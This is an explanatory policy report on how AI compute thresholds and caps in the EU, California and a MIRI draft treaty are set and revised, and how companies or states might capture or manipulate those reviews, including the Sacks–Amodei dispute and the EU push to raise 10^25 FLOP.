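# Capture and strategic manipulation of AI compute-threshold reviews

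## How a compute limit is set and why it has to be revised

Governments that want to regulate the most capable AI models need to identify them early, usually by counting the arithmetic used to train them. An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes data. The total number of arithmetic operations in that process is the model's training compute. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. The European Union and California attach legal duties to models above a fixed number of FLOP, and some treaty proposals would ban training any model above a set limit.

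A compute limit goes out of date because researchers keep finding ways to get a more capable model out of the same amount of computation. Some public body therefore has to re-estimate the limit from time to time and decide whether to change it, in what is called a threshold review. The companies and states bound by the limit have a reason to influence the review because they gain or lose by the result. They could pressure the experts, keep quiet about their own research gains, or block the vote.

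### The numbers in force

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model, while a compute cap is an amount that no one may exceed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, training a model with 10^25 FLOP would keep about 53,000 of those chips busy for a week.

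The two main thresholds in force in December 2026 are the European Union's, at 10^25 FLOP, and California's, at 10^26. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, keeps the original figure, though its level is politically disputed. In California, the threshold defines a "frontier model", and the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A US federal threshold, also 10^26, lasted from October 2023 until President Trump took office and revoked the executive order that set it.

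These laws and the research literature count compute slightly differently. The California Department of Technology counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the one large run that gives a model its general abilities, arguing that later stages usually add about 1 per cent. That was the case in 2024, and the argument would fail for any developer that moved a large part of its training into the later stages. People can therefore dispute what to include even when no one has proposed changing the limit itself.

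No binding international compute cap exists. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was still promising to seek an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Brussels was looking to a global deal after the US midterm elections. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats a cap as a scenario to plan for. Any knowledge of how a cap would be reviewed therefore comes from thresholds in existing law, economic theory and comparable regimes in other fields.

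However, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have written a full draft of a treaty with a cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose position is that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The draft calls the main cap the "Strict Threshold".

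All of these figures are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They deliberately chose a cap below the frontier, partly as a buffer against better algorithms, and they call their numbers guesses that need further study.

### What a fixed number is worth over time

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute, relative to a baseline year. If a method from 2023 needs nine times as much compute as a method from 2025 to reach the same performance, then efficiency in 2025 is 9 on a 2023 baseline. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

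effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

It is the amount of compute that a developer using the baseline year's methods would have needed to get the same result.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate, taken from earlier measurements, that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect and is never revised while efficiency improves at that rate. After one year, a developer training right up to the cap gets the capability that would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. Without breaking any rule, the developer gets the equivalent of 9 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 27 times the cap, after three.

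Keeping the effective level where it was means dividing the cap by the efficiency gain:

new cap = original cap ÷ efficiency gain since the baseline

| Years since baseline | Efficiency | Effective level of an unchanged 10^24 cap | Cap that keeps the effective level at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
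| 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

At this rate the cap has to fall tenfold about every two years. After a little over four years it would be 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft's monitoring begins. A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that much computation in a week. If the cap kept falling, it would come within reach of ordinary consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Finke also points out that without such restrictions a cap only slows progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models trained under it.

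The result depends heavily on the growth rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, the gain over three years is 16-fold, and the corrected cap would be about 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 3.7 × 10^22. Both growth rates are uncertain, and progress is uneven. The transformer, the model design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is close to two years of average progress in a single step, so a review body working from the average would have been badly out of date immediately.

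Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, even though it seems the better thing to regulate because it is closer to what a model can do. Researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to use. Test loss, the model's error rate in predicting text it has not seen, is easy to measure and changes smoothly with compute, but it is only loosely related to what the model can do in the world. Benchmarks of practical skill are more closely related, but scores can jump suddenly and a developer can game them. Researchers also haven't settled whether to test a model before or after fine-tuning, or which prompting techniques to use. These are good objections to using effective compute as a legal trigger, which a company must be able to apply to itself before training starts. But a reviewer still has to estimate efficiency somehow to find out whether 10^24 FLOP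 yields roughly the capability it did three years ago.

Some proposals would write the correction into the law, just as pensions can be tied to inflation, by setting a limit such as "10^25 FLOP of 2023-level effective compute". The limit could then be adjusted without a vote each time, but the dispute would move to whoever calculates the index.

### Why reviews push in both directions

Better algorithms are the obvious reason to lower a compute limit, because they let developers train more capable models under the same limit every year. Heim and Koessler treat the efficiency gain as an upper bound on how far to lower it. Risk also depends on other factors. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, or if institutions learn to cope with the attacks, a model of a given capability would do less harm than before, and the limit could fall more slowly, stay the same or even rise.

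A regulator may also have reason to raise a threshold. It sets the threshold under uncertainty and may later learn that the models just above it are harmless. Over time, more models cross the threshold. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP, and a handful of others that outside estimates put above that level. By 2025, about 30 models worldwide had passed it, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement. As computing gets cheaper, start-ups and university groups cross a threshold meant for the largest companies, and the regulator has to supervise all of them.

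Algorithmic progress adds to this crowding, because smaller developers can do more with the compute they can afford and find larger training runs worth attempting. The same measurement can therefore justify lowering the limit, to keep catching models of a given capability, or raising it, to spare smaller developers. Heim and Koessler describe this as a possible regulatory dilemma. It makes manipulation harder to detect, because an argument for either change can be sincere.

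The wording of the EU AI Act allows the compute threshold to be raised or lowered. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend it in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", so that it reflects the state of the art. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold. It is less clear that better hardware is a reason to raise it, since cheaper chips change who can afford 10^25 operations but not what those operations produce. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency reflects a misunderstanding. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which seems to describe a changing group of frontier models rather than a fixed level of danger.

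These readings lead to very different thresholds. Heim and Koessler report that training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010. At that rate, a threshold meant to follow the frontier would rise from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in three years. A threshold meant to hold capability constant would fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP over the same period if efficiency tripled each year. The two would differ by a factor of more than 1,700 even if everyone involved agreed on every measurement. If the law has not fixed the purpose of a review beforehand, whoever gets to state that purpose makes most of the decision.

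Crowding puts less pressure on a cap, because nobody may lawfully train above it. Pressure to raise a cap would instead rest on evidence that the risk has fallen. Finke calls the trigger for such an increase a relaxation condition and expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy it, whether or not that serves its original purpose. He also expects other actors to spend resources to keep an agreement in place after safe development has become possible.

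### Who carries out a review

In the EU, the Commission decides whether to change the limit and does so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The AI Act sets no timetable beyond "when necessary". According to a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission's AI regulator, the AI Office, should consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts.

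California does have a timetable, under which its Department of Technology must deliver its first review by 1 January 2027 and another every year after that. In each review, the department makes a recommendation to the state Legislature. It must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government, and it must favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria suit a plain count of operations much better than effective compute. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators replaced that power with the annual report.

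The procedure in MIRI's draft is more elaborate because it has to work between rival states. Inspectors from a Coalition Technical Body would see the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP for every training run above 10^22 FLOP. The body could also run its own tests on the resulting models to learn what a given amount of compute now produces. Based on this information, it would propose new thresholds through its Director-General. It would also keep a list of approved training techniques, the only ones allowed in runs above 10^22 FLOP.

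An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, sits above the technical body, and each member can veto that body's decisions. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. In an emergency the Director-General may change a FLOP threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council can also amend the agreement by consensus, and must call a review conference of all parties every three years, the same interval as in the worked example above. If efficiency tripled annually and the cap changed only at conferences, the cap would be 27 times looser by the time each one met. The power to act between conferences and the restrictions on research prevent that.

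The draft does not settle whether an ordinary change to the thresholds takes effect if the Council does nothing, because one article has the technical body propose changes while others have it make them, subject to veto. Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. This is fair, but the same requirement also makes the limits hard to tighten.

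The technical body would keep its test results secret by default. The body may give the parties a summary, and the Director-General may publish more if that seems necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Secrecy protects the developers' methods and keeps dangerous knowledge from spreading, but it would also normally prevent outside scientists from checking the evidence for a new limit.

### Where a review can be bent

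Each of these procedures relies on data, an estimate drawn from the data, people who make the estimate, and a final vote or decision. Someone can manipulate the result at any of these points. No cap has yet gone through a review, so claims about who would want to do this rest mostly on reasoning from incentives.

Developers know how efficient their own methods are, and outsiders mostly do not. Verifying effective compute may require proprietary information, and publishing it could reveal a company's discoveries to competitors, so developers can have legitimate as well as self-serving reasons for silence. A developer already training close to a cap gains from a looser limit, and can get one by letting its methods look less efficient than they are. A developer with few chips but very good algorithms has the opposite incentive. A lower cap would barely constrain it and would take away a richer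 rival's hardware advantage, so it would want evidence of efficiency gains made public, especially about its rivals' methods. California's public consultation was poorly suited to collecting this information because the form told contributors to leave out confidential and proprietary information, and the department may publish every response under the contributor's name.

To turn measurements into an estimate of progress, analysts have to choose a performance measure, a baseline year and a way of handling sudden jumps. The gap between 16-fold and 27-fold shows how much the result can depend on the growth rate they choose. A low estimate leaves the cap higher, which suits companies that own very large data centres and the governments that see those companies as a national asset. A high estimate suits a state that is behind in hardware and wants its rivals limited to a scale it can match. It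 also suits anyone who wants a halt to last as long as possible, for good reasons or bad.

Regulators need experts, who, according to the law journal article on compute thresholds, would come from academia and industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research. Many of them work, have worked or might like to work for the companies that a limit would bind, and those companies gain if the experts favour a looser limit. Less conspicuous interests favour a tighter one. Research groups whose funding depends on concern about AI risk benefit when the risk looks high, and a review body's own staff have more to supervise when the limit is lowered. In the MIRI draft, the power to recall the Director-General, who proposes the numbers, gives the two leading AI states influence over that person.

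The final decision lies with the Commission in Brussels, with the Legislature in California and, in the draft treaty, with a Council whose members each have a veto. Who benefits from delay depends on the kind of limit. A fixed cap becomes looser as algorithms improve, so a state that wants to train more capable models need only withhold its agreement, while a state that wants the limit to stay equally strict must win a new decision each time they improve. A reporting threshold covers more models each year that it isn't raised, so developers who want relief have to campaign for a change, while people who favour wide coverage don't need to act.

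## What counts as capture

Capture means steering a public decision away from its public purpose and towards the interests of those it regulates. People in AI politics often use the word more loosely, sometimes for any rule that a large company supports. But almost any compute threshold suits someone, so a company that gains from a review hasn't necessarily captured it. Protecting a threshold review from capture requires a definition that lets evidence confirm or refute a claim of capture.

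### From Stigler's theory to a stricter test

The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he argued that established firms often want regulation because a government can keep competitors out of a market in ways the firms cannot. The usual example is a licence requirement, which may cost an established company little but keep a newcomer out altogether. On this theory, capture typically produces too much regulation, which harms customers and would-be competitors.

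According to *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), scholars have since widened the idea to include rules that are too weak. Both versions apply to compute limits. A company training close to a cap would normally want it looser, while a low threshold that triggers expensive duties could work as Stigler described.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, proposes a stricter test because a result that pleases an industry proves little by itself. An accuser has to define the public interest in terms that evidence could contradict, then show that the policy moved away from it towards something different that the industry wanted. The accuser also needs evidence that the industry intended the change and acted to get it, and that its action had an effect.

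Wei and colleagues adapted their definition partly from Carpenter's work. They count a policy as captured if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through particular mechanisms. The definition doesn't require intent, so it can include cases where officials simply think as the industry does.

The public interest is the hardest part of capture to define for a compute limit, because the law may not say whether the limit should track a fixed level of capability or move with the frontier. People who agree on every fact can then still disagree about whether capture took place.

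Under a treaty, the regulated parties are states, and they also sit on the body that decides. A state that openly votes for its national interest is using the procedure as designed. It would come closer to capture if it pressured the technical staff to change their estimate before the vote.

### Lobbying, error and advice

| Situation | Does the result depart from the public purpose, in the industry's favour? | Did the industry act to influence it? | Did that action change the result? |
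|---|---|---|---|
| Companies lobby openly and officials turn them down | No | Yes | No |
| Companies lobby openly and persuade officials with sound evidence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewers underestimate algorithmic progress by their own mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Company engineers correct a mistake in the reviewers' estimate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capture | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Open lobbying can still end in capture if it persuades officials to adopt a worse rule. Companies have more access to officials than anyone else. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI-related issues in 2023. One of their interviewees said that 77 per cent of the registered AI meetings of high-level European Commission members that year were with industry. These figures show that officials hear one side more often, which makes capture more likely,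 but they don't show whether the resulting decisions were bad.

Expert advice is difficult to separate from influence because the same person often supplies both. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The officials mixed helpful, expert information with points that suited the company. A compute review would constantly face this problem, since developers have the best data on how efficient their own methods are. Wei and colleagues accept that, for this reason, some industry participation is inevitable and desirable.

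Strategic manipulation is the deliberate distortion of a review's information or procedure. It overlaps with capture, but either can occur without the other. A developer that hides an efficiency gain has manipulated the review even if the reviewers find out and correct for it. Officials who have absorbed an industry's outlook may make a captured decision even if no one concealed anything.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

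Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, with a few in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

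| Channel | Interviews naming it (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shaping which problems, measures and options policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, panels and other lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding, computing resources and posts |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing it selectively |
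| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical expertise or social prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, joint events and close ties with journalists |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying or disrupting the work of standards bodies |

Most of the interviewees worried that influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, the outcome one would expect from Stigler's theory. One European researcher described industry attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act, including by raising its compute thresholds. The interviewees disagreed about the goals of regulation, naming 14 between them, but preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

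The counts show which channels informed people recognised on a list, not how often companies used each one or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews covered US policy before any law on general-purpose AI was being enforced in the US or Europe. The low figure for procedural obstruction is therefore a poor guide to a treaty body where one state can veto a decision.

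Agenda-setting is a particular concern in a threshold review. The former congressional staffer quoted above said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A review of a compute limit consists largely of technical details, so the regulator can't avoid arguing over them.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanisms of capture in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and political contributions to funding research and hyping technology. Two people then independently labelled each of 100 news articles using the list. The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection the experts had made. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, chosen to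 fall around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

They recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms and found at least one in all but 11 articles. Outside the category of public narratives, evasion of existing laws was the most common, including disputed readings of privacy and copyright law.

That total does not mean 249 cases of capture. Birhane and colleagues present the study as descriptive and make no claim about whether the mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome. A company that ignores copyright law should concern a regulator, but it hasn't steered a public decision, so its conduct would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Labelling was also difficult. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

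The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection and 3 per cent of those from Reuters. The study is a useful list of conduct to look for, but it is weak evidence of how common each kind is.

### When companies and independent scientists agree

Suppose a regulator is considering raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Developers whose models are just above the lower figure lobby hard for the change because it would save them money. Scientists with no stake in those companies test a range of models between the two figures and find them harmless, and the regulator raises the threshold.

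This isn't capture, even if the companies cared only about their profits and spent heavily on the campaign, because the result served the public purpose. Wei and colleagues say that capture does not occur when industry wins a policy that benefits the public.

The conclusion depends on the scientists being independent, which is hard to establish in AI research. Many academics rely on companies for the computing resources to study large models, because universities usually lack them. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, recalled standing with a group at an academic conference who were all very critical of corporate influence. When asked whether they had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a large share said they had.

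As the former congressional staffer pointed out, a company can also gain influence without changing anyone's mind, by using professorships, advisory boards and partnerships to support scientists who already hold convenient views. These scientists may all be sincere, but the regulator will hear from more of them than it otherwise would. Their agreement with industry is good evidence only if they had the data and computing power to find that the models were dangerous, and could have published that finding without losing either.

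### When a company asks for a rule that burdens its rivals

The dispute between David Sacks and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concerns a 10^25 FLOP cutoff. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that a qualified third party should test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism. He compared this to how the US aviation regulator treats aircraft.

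In the accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. It also proposed that the duties apply only to developers that trained models above the threshold and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually.

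Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the threshold in October, after a draft bill by Anthropic began circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his post on X, in which he conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but said that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

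On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for federal legislation with five elements, including outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. David Sacks replied the same day that the proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP was about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP of the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Rules meant for those models would therefore also reach developers of much less capable ones, and rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small firms. In September, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that Sacks preferred product liability to an approval system.

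Sacks is describing the mechanism in Stigler's theory, and the arithmetic behind it is sound. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with revenue of $10 billion and half from one with $20 million. Anthropic's size test would exempt the smaller company unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. The largest companies would still have an advantage, since a developer with revenue just over $500 million would spend about 2 per cent of it on compliance, about 20 times the share spent by the $10 billion company.

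The objection about small firms is therefore much weaker against the June framework than against a bare 10^25 cutoff. How far it applies to the bill depends on whether the size test stays in and whether later reviews loosen it. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting a threshold that included $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED's reporter replied that a handful of promising ones arguably could, because a competitive model now costs billions of dollars to develop.

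There is also a public-interest argument for starting with a low threshold. At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP would match one of today's 10^27 runs within four to five years. Anthropic itself says the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability-based threshold may eventually make more sense. Sacks's position amounts to setting the threshold near today's frontier. If smaller training runs then became dangerous, someone would have to win a vote to lower it.

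The evidence about intent is ambiguous. Amodei says he wants responsible practices to spread to the whole industry, and that Anthropic has already begun to follow some of his principles voluntarily. A law requiring those practices would then cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described this strategy in 2024, saying that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. But a company that sincerely believed in its safety practices would also adopt them early and ask for a law.

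Safety advocates objected to the same draft from the opposite side. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. He thought the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that it reflected Anthropic's business interests. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised revisions.

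Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company's draft bill put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in reply, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that people read a circulated bill as what its sponsor is asking for.

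None of this is capture yet by Carpenter and Moss's test, because Congress has not adopted Anthropic's proposal and so has made no decision that could depart from the public interest. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside his own company. The accusation of capture deserves the same scrutiny as the proposal, since investors in start-ups gain from a higher threshold. Wei and colleagues warn that some companies' complaints about capture seem to serve their own interests.

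### When officials share the industry's outlook

Officials can come to think like the industry without being paid. Wei and colleagues call this cultural capture and trace it to shared identity, personal relationships and status. Their interviewees said elected officials who like being close to prestigious people may echo executives, and some executives dismiss experts outside industry as out of date. No interviewee thought regulators already identified with the AI industry in the way scholars have described in finance.

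The chair of a threshold review might believe that a tight cap would give a rival country the lead in AI, and so accept the lowest plausible estimate of algorithmic progress at every review. This would leave the cap higher each time, even though no company had paid the chair or offered them a job.

If the chair formed that belief by studying the evidence, the outcome is a policy disagreement, and people who dislike it should argue with the chair or replace them. If companies spent years promoting the belief to officials through briefings and dinners, Wei and colleagues' definition would cover the case, provided the resulting policy harmed the public. Carpenter and Moss's test could cover it too, but only with evidence that the companies intended the looser limit. Companies might also have lobbied for the chair's appointment because of views the chair already held. Then the capture took place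 at the appointment, and the chair may have behaved honestly throughout.

Birhane and colleagues would record this case more readily. Their list includes governments adopting industry framing, which they define as repeating or considering only industry positions while diminishing others. A reader can spot that in a news article without knowing where the official's views came from, which makes cases easy to count. But the category then includes both officials whom industry persuaded and officials who reached the same views on their own.

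Conflict-of-interest rules won't reveal this kind of influence because there is no payment or job to declare. Many of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought targeted remedies were largely unworkable. The remedies Wei and colleagues listed were general, such as recruiting officials from varied backgrounds and making them aware of the problem.

Reviewers can also adopt the outlook of groups that want tighter limits. Wei and colleagues looked only at companies, but they acknowledge that other interests influence policy. A review chair who took every estimate from safety organisations would not be captured in the sense used here, since a compute limit doesn't regulate those organisations, but the estimates could be just as biased.

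### Evidence that separates capture from agreement

An honest review and a captured one can set the same threshold, so the outcome alone can't show whether capture occurred. Suppose a treaty's stated purpose is to hold capability constant under a cap that began at 10^24 FLOP, and after three years the reviewers lower the cap to 6.3 × 10^22. If efficiency tripled every year, the cap should have been 3.7 × 10^22, so the new one is 1.7 times too high. The reviewers may have relied in good faith on published research estimating that efficiency doubles every nine months, or a developer may have withheld results that would have shown faster progress.

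Asking who benefits doesn't help much either. If the reviewers had made the cap too tight, states with little hardware would have benefited, and we would have suspected them by the same reasoning.

How the reviewers reached the number is better evidence of capture than the number itself. If they publish the purpose, the performance measure and the method before they see any data, outsiders can tell when the reviewers depart from that plan. A record of successive drafts would show whether an estimate changed after a private meeting without any new data. Reviewers could also assess some submissions without knowing who wrote them, which would show whether they give the same argument more weight when it comes from a famous laboratory.

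The most direct evidence of intent would be a company's own records. For example, a developer might tell reviewers that its methods improved twofold in a year when its internal tests showed a threefold improvement. That gap would be hard to explain as a difference of opinion unless the two figures measured different things. Inspectors, courts and whistleblowers can sometimes obtain such records, but academics seldom can. Wei and colleagues relied on interviews partly because most information about industry influence isn't public.

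When a company supports a rule that would burden it more than its rivals, that is a fairly good sign that its support is sincere. Support for a rule that would burden its rivals more could be sincere or self-interested, which is a reason to look more closely at whether the rule is justified.

Repeated errors in the same direction are more suspicious than a single one. If honest mistakes were equally likely to make a limit too loose or too tight, five loose results in a row would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Honest reviewers who kept using the same flawed method could also err the same way each time, so the pattern would not be conclusive. Five reviews would take five years if they were annual, as in California, and fifteen under a treaty that changed its cap only at conferences held every three years.

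## The dispute over raising the European Union's threshold

The European Union's threshold has come closer than any other to a full review. Since January 2025, governments, companies and scientists have been asking the Commission to change the figure of 10^25 FLOP, and their requests are on the public record. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Commission has made a decision. Under existing law, the threshold triggers duties rather than capping compute, but most of the pressure has been to raise it, as would probably also happen with a cap.

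### How 10^25 became law

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). France, Germany and Italy resisted late in the talks, jointly arguing in November 2023 that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. They proposed that developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Two start-ups, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, hoped to compete with American laboratories. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

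In December 2023, negotiators agreed to keep binding rules but split them into two levels. Developers of every general-purpose model have some duties, and heavier ones apply to models above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure the US government had chosen about six weeks earlier. The three governments had lost the argument over binding rules, but so few models exceeded the threshold at first that most European developers faced only the lighter duties.

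The deal also included a way to change the threshold. An earlier text of the Act that the search company Algolia posted online has the same figure and the same power to amend it, under a different article number. The final wording, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to update the threshold but lets it judge when an update is needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act has no automatic adjustment formula that would settle this.

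The Commission writes and adopts any delegated act that changes the threshold. The Parliament or the Council can then object, normally within three months, but neither can substitute its own number. Anyone who wants a different threshold therefore has to persuade the Commission, which can keep the existing one by doing nothing.

### The push for a higher number

France was the first to ask for a change. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) described a French government document, dated 20 January 2025, that called for the Commission to update the threshold and its accompanying criteria by 2 August 2025, when the duties would begin to apply. France didn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down, but the rest of the document suggests it wanted a higher one. The document was France's contribution to a package for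 simplifying EU law, and it also sought a pause in new legislation and more support for European AI start-ups. France also wanted to extend the Digital Markets Act, which restricts dominant technology companies, to the whole AI industry.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before 2 August 2025. The paper was a response to the Commission's consultation on how to apply the rules.

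Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that by the end of July France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update to the threshold on 18 September, and preferred to keep it separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

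A group of experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now warns about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported revising the threshold. They wanted a rebuttal mechanism that would let a developer above the threshold show that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines already allow something similar. A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

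Rebuttal reduces the harm done by a threshold that is too low, because a harmless model can be exempted. But it also gives the developer a reason to make its model look weak, and the developer knows best which tests the model will fail. The regulator would have to run its own tests, or at least compare the developer's evidence with what the developer tells its customers.

On 14 October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house scientific service, published six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. It had managed a pool of 15 experts from September 2024 to June 2025, working closely with the AI Office. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Lennart Heim, wrote the study on compute thresholds. They recommended using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better algorithms make it harder each year to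 match a number of operations to a fixed level of capability. They also proposed regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

The study does not represent the Commission's position, as its editors state in a disclaimer. Erben and colleagues thought science alone couldn't settle which models the threshold should cover, because the answer depends on what the law is for.

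In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay many of the Act's duties. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, complained that the package missed the chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold". The group's members include Amazon, Apple and Google (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). Two months later, CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made eight recommendations, none about the threshold. The group may have accepted that the Commission wanted to deal with the threshold separately, or decided that deadlines mattered more.

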